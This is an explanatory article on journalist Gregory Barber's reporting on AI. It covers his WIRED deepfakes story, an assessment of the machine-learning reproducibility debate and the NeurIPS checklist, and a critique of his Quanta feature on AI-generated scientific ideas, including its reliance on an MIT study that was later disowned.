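# Gregory Barber's WIRED reporting on AI research, models and companies

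## Who is Gregory Barber, and what did he cover at WIRED?

Gregory Barber is a science and technology journalist in San Francisco. From 2019 to December 2023 he was a staff writer at WIRED, an American magazine that has covered new technology and its effects on business, politics and culture since 1993. He now works as a freelancer and writes mostly about mathematics, climate and energy. Artificial intelligence was apparently a small part of his work at WIRED, and independent records confirm his byline on only one AI story there.

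The following account does not draw directly on any WIRED article. It describes Barber's stories for the magazine only as far as other people have reported their content, which is too little to fully judge his choice of sources or his wording.

### Career

Barber has a bachelor's degree in computer science and English literature from Columbia University, according to Roush's *Wired staff writer Barber departs*, a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News. His beat at WIRED was energy and the environment, according to the same notice and a biography from his time there on National Observer, a Canadian news site that lists eight articles under his name. Neither source gives the year he started on that beat. He was writing for the magazine's business section in May 2019 and had published a long feature on a lithium mine by June 2021, so he probably changed beats between those dates.

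That feature, "The Lithium Mine vs. the Wildflower," has drawn more outside comment than any of Barber's other WIRED stories. It covered a dispute in the Nevada desert, where mining lithium for electric-car batteries could wipe out a rare species of buckwheat. The American Geophysical Union, a society of earth and space scientists, gave it the 2022 Walter Sullivan Award, a $5,000 prize for science features written to a deadline of more than a week. AGU (2022) reported that the judges admired the detail of the geology and botany and Barber's even-handedness. One judge wrote that the story "treats multiple, sometimes conflicting viewpoints with care." Another liked how he handled the "shades of grey" in choosing between a plant and a mineral that share the same soil.

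The praise is somewhat relevant to his AI reporting, since a writer on AI also has to deal fairly with technical disputes in which more than one side has a case. But it came from judges in the earth sciences and was for one long feature, so it doesn't show how he handled a short news story about software.

WIRED laid Barber off in December 2023, almost certainly on Thursday the 7th. The notice of his departure is undated but places the layoffs in the previous week. Roush's *Articles editor Eilenberg among Wired layoffs* (2023), posted on Tuesday, December 12, also places them in the week before. Three days later, Roush's *Wired layoffs total 20, SFGate reports* (2023) quoted the San Francisco news site SFGate as reporting that staff learned of the cuts "last Thursday." Only December 7 fits both posts. Barber's activity is consistent with that date, since he shared a new WIRED story on November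 28 and was writing for Heatmap, a climate and energy publication, by April 2024.

Barber was one of about 20 people laid off, at least 15% of the staff by workers' accounts. WIRED's owner, Condé Nast, had announced in November that it would cut about 5% of its workforce, around 270 jobs, so the magazine lost a much larger share of its staff than the company average. MediaPost's *Wired Layoffs Exceed the 5% Announced By Conde Nast* repeated SFGate's figures but noted that MediaPost could not verify them by its deadline. Condé Nast's chief executive, Roger Lynch, blamed pressure on digital advertising, falling traffic from social media and audiences moving to short video. The WIRED layoffs included reporters covering labor, health, artificial intelligence, space and science, along with several editors. None of these accounts connects Barber's layoff to anything he had written.

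Barber has since written for several publications. On his Bluesky profile, he lists The New York Times, Quanta and MIT Technology Review, and says he teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. He wrote an article for Heatmap on why Hawaii, a chain of volcanic islands, gets so little of its power from underground heat, and an essay for The New York Times on listening to baseball on the radio. His April 2025 feature for MIT Technology Review examined Apple's plan to become carbon neutral partly by planting millions of eucalyptus trees in Brazil, a plan that some ecologists and local residents doubt. His interest began more than a year earlier, when Apple announced a "carbon neutral" watch. The feature isn't about AI, but it is the clearest case in his recent work of investigating a large technology company's public claim.

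Quanta Magazine, which covers mathematics and basic science, lists seven articles by Barber between January 2025 and September 2026. Five are about pure mathematics, including one on a new proof of the four-color theorem. Another is about the mathematics of climate tipping points, and one, from April 30, 2025, is about AI in science.

### The WIRED stories on AI

*Deepfakes Are Getting Better, But They're Still Easy to Spot* is the only article confirmed as Barber's. WIRED published it in its business section on May 26, 2019, and the archive of the Cyber-Physical Systems Virtual Organization, a research network, lists him as the author.

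A deepfake is a video, image or recording in which software has replaced or invented someone's face or voice. Deepfakes are made with machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by hand. The software is usually a neural network, which is made of layers of simple connected units, and training sets the strength of each connection. In a common method of swapping faces, the network trains on many pictures of two people. It learns to reduce either face to a pose and an expression, then to rebuild each person's face from that description. If an operator feeds it the first person's expressions and has it rebuild the second person's face, the second person appears to say what the first one said.

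The catalogue entry's short abstract mentions worries that people are getting better at making deepfakes and that someone could use them maliciously to change how the public sees a public figure. The cataloguers filed the story under "cognitive security," the protection of people's beliefs and judgment from manipulation. Together with the headline, this suggests that the story covered a growing capability, its limit at the time and its danger. But editors often write headlines, and a cataloguer wrote the abstract, so neither is safe evidence of Barber's own emphasis. The headline's reassurance was about the deepfakes of spring 2019, and it no longer holds for the synthetic video that people can make today.

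The entry also lists Tim Hwang, Robert Chesney and Siwei Lyu as "secondary authors." They are much more likely to be people Barber quoted than people who wrote the story with him. Hwang worked on AI policy, Chesney is a law professor who has written on deepfakes and national security, and Lyu is a computer scientist who develops ways of detecting deepfakes. If so, they would be a good mix of sources for the subject, with none of them there to speak for a company selling the technology. But the list doesn't show how much space Barber gave each of them, or whether he challenged anything they said.

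WIRED's 2019 story on whether AI researchers can reproduce one another's results is not on the list for now. *Are Those Results Reproducible?*, an item in the AI newsletter The Batch, credits the story to the magazine, which doesn't show who wrote it.

Reporters on AI often work from preprints, research papers posted publicly before peer review. A journalist may therefore be describing a result that no independent specialist has checked, and has to find people who can assess it. The subject also changed during Barber's years at WIRED. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew public attention to large language models, neural networks that are trained on large amounts of text and can write, answer questions and reason in words. By the time of the layoffs a year later, these models dominated AI news. Barber's one confirmed story predates this change, so it is not evidence of how he would have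 covered the models.

AI seems to have been a minority interest in Barber's career at WIRED, which became mainly one of energy reporting, though there is no complete list of his stories from which to calculate a percentage. The other WIRED articles that can be linked to him by title are all about energy or the environment: the lithium feature, and two that he shared on Bluesky, one on the fire risk of large grid batteries and one on a new kind of geothermal plant in Nevada that helps to power Google's data centers. Both biographies also give this as his beat. This evidence leans toward his later years, since the award came from earth scientists, the biographies describe the job he held later on, and the Bluesky posts begin only in November 2023. The record is thinnest for his first year or two at the magazine, when he wrote about deepfakes, and he may well have written more about AI then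 than it confirms.

### WIRED's own stance on AI

In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes widely about AI, said that WIRED's coverage of AI differs from its early coverage of the internet. Kevin Kelly, the magazine's founding executive editor, agreed.

In its early years, WIRED was openly excited about technology. In the first issue, in 1993, co-founder Louis Rossetto compared the digital revolution to a typhoon sweeping through people's lives, and over the following years the magazine focused heavily on the spread of computer networks. The company also had a financial interest in that spread. It started the website Hotwired in October 1994, sold some of the web's first banner advertisements on it, and opened a search engine, HotBot, in 1996. Condé Nast bought the magazine in 1998, a string of editors followed, and by 2025 WIRED was known as much for its political reporting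 on the Trump administration as for its coverage of gadgets. Any of this could explain a change of tone between the two periods, as could a changed view of technology.

The strength of the comparison depends on which articles Mollick chose and how he judged them. It concerns the magazine as a whole, almost three years after Barber left, so it is not evidence of how he reported on AI.

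## What did WIRED's 2019 story on reproducibility report, and has it held up?

WIRED's *Artificial Intelligence Confronts a 'Reproducibility' Crisis* was online by September 18, 2019, less than four months after Barber's deepfakes article. The byline is still unconfirmed, so the story's record reflects on Barber only if he wrote it. Its central concern has held up well. The remedy it covered, a checklist for authors, has a weaker record, and researchers still disagree about whether "crisis" is the right word.

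### The story and the checklist

Research is reproducible if other researchers can reach the same result using what a paper reports and shares. According to the newsletter item *Are Those Results Reproducible?*, WIRED reported that people in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, were asking colleagues to be more open about the hardware, software and computing power behind their results, which would let other labs economize when repeating the work. The item also describes a new checklist for authors at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a major AI research meeting. It opens with the argument that well-funded labs tend to get better results, which poorer labs often can't replicate. WIRED may have made that argument, or the newsletter's writers may have added it.

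*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020), an account of the 2019 program, reprints the checklist's 17 items. For each model or algorithm, authors had to say whether the paper included a clear description, an analysis of its complexity (the time, memory and amount of data it needs), and a link to the source code with a list of the other software the code relies on. For each theoretical claim, they had to say whether the paper stated the result, explained the assumptions and gave a complete proof.

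The other 11 items covered figures and tables of experimental results. Five were about data and settings:

- how the authors collected the data, and how much they had
- a link to the dataset or simulation
- any data they left out, and how they processed the rest
- how they divided the data between training the model, tuning it and testing it
- the hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers choose before training, such as how fast a network adjusts its connections. Authors had to give the range they considered, how they picked the best values and what those values were.

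The remaining six were about running the experiments and reporting the scores:

- the exact number of evaluation runs
- how the authors ran the experiments
- a definition of the measure or statistic they reported
- error bars
- an average result together with its variation
- the computers they used

These rules were less strict than they sounded in the newsletter, according to which authors "must" support figures and tables with open data or a simulation. Authors had to fill in the form, but they could answer "no" or "not applicable" to any item. NeurIPS also expected code for accepted papers that tested a new algorithm, but it didn't enforce this, and the code wasn't due until the deadline for final versions.

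The answers showed that researchers' habits still had to change considerably. Researchers said they had clearly defined their statistics in 87% of submissions, but they considered error bars not applicable to the results in 36%. Only 9% of submissions were mainly about theory, so roughly a quarter of all submissions were apparently experimental papers that treated error bars as not applicable. Some answers may also have overstated what researchers had done. About 40% of authors reported supplying code with their first submission, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers.

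### Why the number of runs matters

The newsletter singled out the number of runs as the crucial item. Training a neural network usually starts from random connection strengths, so the same method can score differently each time. A researcher who runs the method many times and reports only the best score will make it look better than it is.

Suppose a method's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 2. The best of several runs will average 80 + 2 × *e*, where *e* is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard bell curve. With 5 runs, *e* is about 1.16, so the best score averages 82.3. With 50 runs of the same method, *e* is about 2.25, so the best score averages 84.5.

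Another lab that ran this method once would have about a 12% chance of reaching 82.3, and about a 1% chance of reaching 84.5. It would probably conclude that the result didn't reproduce, even if every number in the paper was accurate. The ranking of methods would also be less reliable, because a better method that averages 82 would usually lose to this one if its inventors could afford only one run. Extra runs take computing time, so a rich lab can in effect buy a higher score. Readers could detect this from the number of runs, the average and the variation, which are all on the checklist, because the average stays near 80 however many runs there are.

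Pineau and colleagues cite several studies in which new methods often did no better than older ones once researchers searched the hyperparameters more thoroughly or changed the random starting point. A stronger safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and their plans for experiments and analysis before they run anything. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) mentions several workshops at major machine-learning conferences that accepted only preregistered work.

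### What happened when researchers tried to reproduce AI papers

In a study also published in 2019, Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers by implementing their algorithms from scratch. He succeeded with 63.5%. Pineau and colleagues report that he reproduced 85% of results when the authors helped him and 4% when they didn't reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, so the gap probably overstates the effect of their help.

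In a second test, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected the ten most cited experimental AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and allowed up to 40 hours of work on each paper. They did not attempt eight of the 30, which needed new data or special hardware. Of the other 22, they reproduced six fully and five partly, failed to reproduce six and got no result for five. The usual summary, that half of the papers were reproduced, refers to 11 of the 22 attempted, which is 37% of all 30. The standard for partial success was also low, since only one experiment had to match. However, the team finished every experiment for only three papers, and more time might have improved the results for some of the others.

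They also argued that Raff's figure was probably too high. He had picked papers that suited his own software library, which favored statistical methods, and years of similar work would have made each new attempt easier. Their own sample of highly cited papers may also overstate how reproducible the field is, because other researchers had already found that work useful.

The clearest pattern was that the team had more success when the original authors had shared code as well as data. It reproduced, at least in part, six of the seven papers with public code and data (86%), but only five of the 15 with public data alone (33%). Because the groups are tiny, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 49% to 97% and 15% to 58% respectively, so the direction of the difference is more believable than the exact percentages. Messy or incomplete code was still good enough. Vague descriptions of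 data did more harm. The attempt failed in all five cases where the dataset online differed from the one in the paper, and in all four where the paper didn't explain how the authors had split the data.

This supports the general concern in WIRED's story better than its emphasis on hardware and computing power. Among the 22 papers, a lack of hardware or software caused a problem only once. But the team had already excluded the papers with the most demanding hardware, including the one on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. Pineau and colleagues point out that other researchers reproduced AlphaGo within months of its release. A large lab could reproduce work that a small team couldn't attempt, which is close to the newsletter's point about money. Gundersen and colleagues also warn about experiments on large language models whose code and training data are private. Outsiders may find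 those almost impossible to reproduce, whatever their budget.

### Have papers become easier to reproduce?

AI researchers now share code and data much more often. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to search 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 for seven details, including code, data and hardware. They checked a sample of its answers by hand. Among experimental papers, the share with public code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with both public code and open data rose from 11% to 64%.

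They estimated from this that the reproducible share of papers rose from 28% to 64%, without rerunning any experiments. They multiplied the share of papers with code and data by 86%, multiplied the share with data alone by 33%, and added the results. The rise in sharing is solid evidence, but the 64% is a rough guess because both rates come from one small study of the 22 famous papers, all published by 2016.

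Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026), in *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, looked more closely at fewer papers. They scored 918 experimental papers, published from 2022 to 2024 at five conferences and in two journals, on how much work the documentation would leave for someone trying to repeat the study, but they didn't try to repeat the studies themselves. One author did most of the scoring. A second reader checked 46 papers and largely agreed on everything except how much expertise a paper demanded, and the team then dropped that score.

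Code was still the weakest part. The team estimates that 94% of the datasets were public, but only about 71% of papers released their code, and 6.7% of the code links were empty or broken. Award-winning papers were no easier to reproduce than others. The scores do seem to be related to actual reproducibility. When the team applied them to the 22 famous papers, worse documentation of code went with fewer successful reproductions, although the correlation was moderate (-0.37). The team left out the cost of computing, so the study doesn't show whether poorer labs are at a growing disadvantage.

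### Did the checklist help?

The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. But NeurIPS had introduced a code policy along with the checklist, and ICML, another large machine-learning conference, reached 67% in 2019 with a code policy and no checklist. Only 34% of NeurIPS reviewers said the checklist answers helped them evaluate a paper. Pineau and colleagues, who organized the program, wrote that they had no conclusive evidence that it improved the quality of papers.

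Later evidence is mostly discouraging. Coakley and colleagues compared yearly growth in the share of papers that included each of their seven details, before and after each conference adopted a checklist or, in one case, an optional statement. Growth was faster afterward in 15 of 35 comparisons, which is no better than chance. The test is slightly unfair to checklists, since the share can't keep growing at the same rate once most papers include a detail. Code and data sharing was already rising well before 2019. At NeurIPS, five of the seven details grew faster after 2019, but code and open data were not among them.

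Hardware was the main exception. The share of NeurIPS papers that described it had been growing by 0.8 percentage points a year, and after the checklist arrived it grew by 11.7. So the checklist probably did get researchers to disclose one of the details that WIRED reported their colleagues were asking for. But Gundersen and colleagues had found that a description of the computers made little difference to whether they could reproduce a paper.

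A comparison of two conferences also suggests that the checklist matters less than the habits of the people filling it in. In 2024, 98.8% of the NeurIPS papers that Snelleman and colleagues sampled contained the checklist, which was by then compulsory. At ICLR, a similar conference that only encourages a short statement on reproducibility, 15.8% of papers had one. Papers at both conferences were documented about equally well. The NeurIPS rules may still have improved documentation at ICLR, because authors often submit papers rejected by one conference to the other.

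### Was "crisis" the right word?

Others had described a reproducibility crisis in AI before WIRED did. Matthew Hutson's *Artificial intelligence faces reproducibility crisis* (2018) had appeared in Science 19 months earlier, and researchers had been holding workshops on the problem since at least 2017. Will Douglas Heaven wrote about it again in MIT Technology Review in 2020. Hutson compared AI's troubles with those of psychology and medicine, and blamed unpublished code and results that were sensitive to training conditions. His diagnosis has held up better than a focus on hardware. The replication of famous papers supports his point about code, and the example of the best of 50 runs shows how sensitivity to training conditions can make results misleading.

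In February 2019, the BBC and MIT Technology Review had also run headlines linking machine learning to a crisis in science, but they were about a different problem. Genevera Allen, a statistician at Rice University, had warned in a talk that machine learning could mislead scientists in other fields, partly because many common techniques always make a prediction and don't report how uncertain it is. In Rice News' *Q&A with Genevera Allen* (2019), she said that the size of the reaction had surprised her and that the reproducibility crisis was not her area of research. Argamon (2019), in *People Cause Replication Problems, Not Machine Learning*, called the headlines alarming and blamed poor methods.

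The word "crisis" has its strongest support in the debate about science that uses machine learning. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews from 17 fields that had found errors in 294 papers. The common fault was leakage, in which a model gains information during training that it wouldn't have in real use, for example when test data ends up in the training data. In studies predicting civil wars, the apparent advantage of complex models over much older statistical methods vanished once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors. They called this a crisis because the failures were systemic and no field had an agreed way to prevent them. But they distinguished it from problems in research on machine-learning methods, which the NeurIPS checklist was mainly for, so the 294 papers don't show that WIRED's headline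 was right.

Gundersen argued in an online magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that research on AI itself had a reproducibility crisis. He cited a poll by the journal Nature in which 52% of 1,576 researchers saw a significant crisis. The poll is weak evidence about AI because it was a short online questionnaire about science in general. His later replication work is much better evidence, but he is also an author of both 2026 studies, so the case depends heavily on one group of researchers.

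Joelle Pineau and colleagues doubted that AI had the same trouble as other sciences. Because Raff did much better with the authors' help, they suggested that the field might have a "reporting problem", meaning that the results were often sound but the papers left out what others needed to repeat them. Nature's *This AI researcher is trying to ward off a reproducibility crisis* (2019), published three months after WIRED's story, described Pineau as trying to keep the crisis from reaching AI, which implies that it hadn't done so yet.

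"Reporting problem" fits most of the evidence better. Sharing was already improving when WIRED's story came out, and most of the failures researchers have since traced began with missing code or unclear data. Neither would be true if the field's main trouble were false results. The milder term doesn't cover the gains that disappeared under fairer tuning, however. In those cases, a fuller report would have shown that there was no advance to reproduce.

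## How did Barber report on AI in science after WIRED?

On April 30, 2025, more than a year after leaving WIRED, Barber published a long feature in Quanta Magazine, *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, on whether AI can come up with scientific ideas, not just process data. He wrote it for different editors and had far more room than a short news story allows, so it can't stand in for his WIRED work. But it shows how he chooses sources and weighs claims about AI. He was good at finding scientists who disagreed for interesting reasons. He was much less careful with a striking economics study, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disowned 16 days after the feature came out.

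### The three main cases

The article opens with Mario Krenn, who in 2014 was a doctoral student in physics at the University of Vienna. He and his fellow students had spent months at the blackboard trying to design an experiment to observe a particular quantum state. Such experiments usually send a laser beam through lenses, crystals and mirrors, and the hard part is choosing how to arrange them. Krenn had read about an IBM system that invented recipes, so he wrote a program, Melvin, to combine laboratory components in a similar way. He ran it overnight and had a design by morning. The design was asymmetric, unlike the state they wanted, and his adviser, Anton Zeilinger, suspected that some bias had kept the students from finding it. The experiment took another four years and was successful.

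Google's "AI co-scientist," announced in early 2025, is a more general system. Several AI agents propose answers to a research question, debate them and rank them. Before the announcement, Google asked two microbiologists at Imperial College London, José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa, to try it. They gave it a question about how a type of virus spreads its genetic information. Their own unpublished experiments had already answered the question. The system proposed the hypothesis they had confirmed, along with a number of poor ideas.

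This was a better test than a question with a published answer, which the system could have looked up. But it was only one question, and Barber doesn't report how many ideas the system produced or how highly it ranked the right one. Penadés and Costa could pick out the good idea because they knew the answer. Scientists who didn't know it might have had to test several ideas in the laboratory, which could take months. The two microbiologists concluded that Google had shown them something like a very powerful search engine, able to find the missing piece of a puzzle in the existing literature.

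In both cases people chose the question and the software found an answer. Krenn's 2024 survey comes closer to the article's title. He trained an AI system on millions of research papers, had it generate personalized research ideas, and asked more than 100 scientists to rate them. Most got 1 out of 5, but about a quarter got 4 or 5, meaning "interesting" or "very interesting." Krenn called that a good start and doubted he could produce so many interesting ideas himself.

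Barber gives no ratings for ideas written by people to compare with the 25%. An interesting idea may also be wrong or impossible to test. And at least one skeptic, Ana Bastos, an Earth systems scientist at Leipzig University, declined to take part in the survey because she objected to the project itself. If others did the same, the remaining raters were probably friendlier to AI than scientists in general, and the ratings were too high.

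### Enthusiasts and doubters

Robert Fickler was probably Barber's best choice of source, because he worked on the Melvin experiment and still talks to Krenn regularly, but disagrees with him about what it means. Fickler accepts Krenn's account of what happened but thinks Melvin made the work faster, not more creative. He felt that the students could have found the design too, then added, "But we didn't." Nobody can settle this, because nobody knows how long the students would have needed. Krenn concedes that it is hard to see how such programs could produce a change as deep as Einstein's theory of gravity.

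Bastos, who uses machine learning in her own research, has a broader objection. She told Krenn that speeding up the supply of ideas would make science "less disruptive, less human and less diverse." A colleague of hers had predicted that AI would solve climate modeling within five years and that physics could then go in the trash. Barber clearly explains her reply that AI weather models tend to play down the most extreme events, learn from an atmosphere that is now changing, and have far more data for next week's weather than for the distant climate. She also told Barber that work that uses AI gets grants and publications more easily, which he reports as her impression, without figures.

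Later research partly supports Bastos. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026), a post on an economics blog, quotes the main results of a study in Nature by Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement among scientists. Productive and well-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the publication and citation figures don't measure its benefit. The fall in topics is small, and the blog post warns against treating any of the numbers as absolutes. Still, this is roughly the pattern Bastos feared. Riddle's NPR report, *AI is helping individual scientists, study suggests — but not science* (2026), focuses on the same contrast. An early version of the study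 was public by December 2024, so Barber could have cited it.

Jennifer Listgarten, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, applies AI to biology and considers speed one of its great promises. But she had become tired of people asking how ChatGPT and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, would "solve" science, and she wrote a polemical article in Nature Biotechnology in reply. AlphaFold learned from decades of published experiments on protein structure that had cost about $20 billion. Few fields have such data or questions so well suited to AI training. Some researchers hope to get around the shortage by training AI on data from other AI systems or by relying on large language models. Listgarten expects both to disappoint and thinks scientists will have to do more experiments.

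Her argument is the most useful part of the article because it helps readers judge new claims about AI in science. They can ask whether the field has a large, carefully labeled body of data and whether a model can learn to answer its question.

### Whom and what Barber left out

Barber quotes nobody from an AI company, although one of his three main cases, the co-scientist, is a Google product and he mentions startups raising money on the promise of "scientific superintelligence." This keeps publicity out of the article, but it also means that nobody answers for the co-scientist or tells readers how often it fails. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president at Google DeepMind, has since written an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that describes a shift toward AI agents that generate hypotheses. Someone with that view could have answered Bastos and Listgarten directly. An independent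 specialist in language models would have been even more useful, because the article's main judgment of how well these systems reason comes from a microbiologist.

He mostly covers risks to science as a profession: less variety, unchecked citations, skewed funding, and AI that might one day decide which papers to publish. He doesn't raise deliberate misuse, although his examples include designing proteins and explaining how viruses spread genes, and the same abilities could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. He mentions Krenn's hope that robots might carry out experiments planned by AI, but doesn't say who would supervise them. He also doesn't ask what happens to unpublished ideas that scientists enter into a company's system. Some of these omissions are reasonable because the feature is about creativity. It was also part of a Quanta Magazine series called "Science, Promise and Peril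 in the Age of AI," so the editors may have left other dangers to other articles.

### The study that MIT disowned

Barber's evidence that AI can make scientists unhappy came from a preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a large American company had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in its materials laboratory. A scientist would specify the properties of a material, and the tool would suggest "recipes" for new compounds that might have them. The company had supposedly assigned research teams at random to three waves of access, starting in May 2022. This would have let Toner-Rodgers compare scientists who had the tool with similar scientists still waiting for it, and separate its effect from other changes at the company.

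The results he reported were dramatic:

- Scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patent applications and produced 17% more product prototypes.
- The top tenth of scientists increased their output by 81%, while the bottom third gained little. He attributed this to the best scientists' skill at spotting which suggestions deserved a test.
- The share of time that scientists spent thinking up materials fell from nearly half to under 16%, and the time they spent judging candidates rose by 74%.
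- In a survey, 82% were less satisfied with their work, mainly because it used less of their creativity and skill.

MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 16, 2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked the preprint server arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn and said that its author, Toner-Rodgers, was no longer at MIT. It didn't disclose the outcome of its internal review, citing student privacy laws and its own policy. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, MIT economists whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in the paper, said that they had reported concerns about it to the university. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a writer with a background in materials science, concluded that he had probably invented the data, which MIT has not said publicly.

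Quanta's editors left Barber's text intact but added a note at the top quoting MIT's statement, marked six passages with an asterisk, and added a second note at the end, dated May 19. This is honest, since readers learn of the problem before they reach the figures and can see what the magazine originally published. But the argument still relies on false support. Barber had used the study to introduce a discussion of whether scientists enjoy working with AI, and had asked Listgarten to explain the unhappiness. She suggested that people like to feel that an idea is their own. That may be true, but the result she was explaining may never have existed. Without the study, the article's most direct evidence on satisfaction is positive. Philip Romero, a protein engineer at Duke University, told Barber that satisfaction in his own field was "way up."

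Barber also made smaller mistakes unrelated to the quality of the data. He wrote that the scientists "obtained 39% more patents," but Toner-Rodgers had counted applications because approval typically takes two years. The 17% rise was in prototypes, not finished products. Barber also implied that Toner-Rodgers was already at MIT in 2022. Toner-Rodgers was a second-year student when the Wall Street Journal covered the paper in December 2024, so he had probably started in 2023, after the supposed experiment began. In his original text, Barber didn't mention that the study was a preprint or that its author had not named the company.

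### How other outlets reported the study

Most of the press had already made the same central mistake. Lahart's Wall Street Journal article, *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive*, quoted Acemoglu calling the research "fantastic" and Autor saying he was "floored." When MIT disowned the paper, the Journal reported it and acknowledged having covered the original, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *MIT Says It No Longer Stands Behind Student's AI Research Paper*.

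Toner-Rodgers described his findings in The Atlantic's podcast episode *The Scientist vs. the Machine*, released on January 14, 2025. The magazine later put an editor's note above the episode's description. Unlike Quanta's notes, it states that arXiv had removed the paper, partly over "incomplete Institutional Review Board requirements," and that the magazine had asked Toner-Rodgers for comment and received no reply. Quanta's notes show readers more clearly which claims to distrust, though asterisks are easier to add to text than to audio.

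The AI news site The Decoder had reported the study's figures without any outside comment in *AI-supported research discovers 44% more new materials than conventional teams*. It covered MIT's decision in a separate article, *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, but apparently added no warning to the first, so people who had read only that one could miss the correction. By then, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service had also referred to the study, according to Stanford's catalogue *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

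### What could a reporter have checked?

Confirming that the experiment took place would have been the most useful check. Toner-Rodgers didn't name the company, but few American companies employ over a thousand scientists to discover materials. The BS Detector listed only four plausible candidates, 3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning, and none fitted well. A reporter could have called all four in a day, or asked Toner-Rodgers to arrange a confidential conversation with someone at the laboratory. Companies often insist on secrecy, so a refusal wouldn't have proved anything, but it would have been a reason to describe the findings as unconfirmed.

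The paper also gave a reference number for MIT's ethics approval of the survey. Barber could have asked Toner-Rodgers for the approval letter or asked MIT to confirm the approval. This might have exposed a problem, given arXiv's later complaint about incomplete requirements.

The BS Detector also found it suspicious that nearly every measure improved clearly, since large experiments on people at work usually give messier results. In the last month of data, the company had fired some scientists, and 83% of them were in the quarter with the weakest judgment, as the paper's theory would predict. The materials science was odd too, because Toner-Rodgers had used a single scale of novelty for materials as different as metal alloys and polymers without explaining how he made them comparable.

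But consulting a materials scientist might not have been enough. A reader commented on The BS Detector that Nature's news team had asked one, Robert Palgrave, for his view. Palgrave had questions about the methods, but another reader replied that these hadn't made him doubt the study was real. Specialists who review a paper usually assume that the data exists.

Barber had more time than the reporters who covered the study in December. Futurism reported that a computer scientist had raised doubts in January, and MIT began its review in early February, almost three months before his article came out. The review was confidential, so he can't be blamed for not knowing about it. But Acemoglu and Autor's praise was by then out of date, and if he had asked either of them for a new comment, he might have noticed that they wouldn't give one. Even without asking, he could accurately have told readers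 that the company was anonymous and that nobody outside it had seen the data. As with AI papers whose data and code stay private, no outsider could have repeated the work.

### How have the article's judgments aged?

The article's claim about reasoning has aged worst. In April 2025, Barber wrote, paraphrasing Penadés, that the reasoning skills of generative AI were "still quite weak." He added that the systems often struggled with basic math and with hypothetical situations missing from their training data. In 2026, AI systems proved major open conjectures in mathematics, so the remark is not a reasonable description of the best systems now.

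Barber's "still" implied that this could change, but he didn't say how fast it was changing or distinguish the ordinary chatbots of the time from the "advanced reasoning models" he mentions elsewhere in the article. He also concluded from this weakness that people had "every right to be skeptical" of any machine purported to reason scientifically. A specialist could have told him which failures were likely to persist and which were already disappearing.

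Penadés's other doubt has held up better. He wondered whether a machine could ask a very good question, which he considered the most valuable part of research. Proving a famous conjecture doesn't show that a machine can do this, because mathematicians had already stated the conjecture and decided it mattered.

The proofs count against part of Listgarten's argument. She doubted that general language models would produce new insights in fields they had not mastered, and AI has now done so in mathematics. But mathematics is an unusually favorable case because a proof can be checked without a laboratory, so an AI system can easily try an argument, find the error and try again. A new hypothesis about a protein or the climate needs measurements that may not exist yet, so her point about scarce data still holds in those fields.
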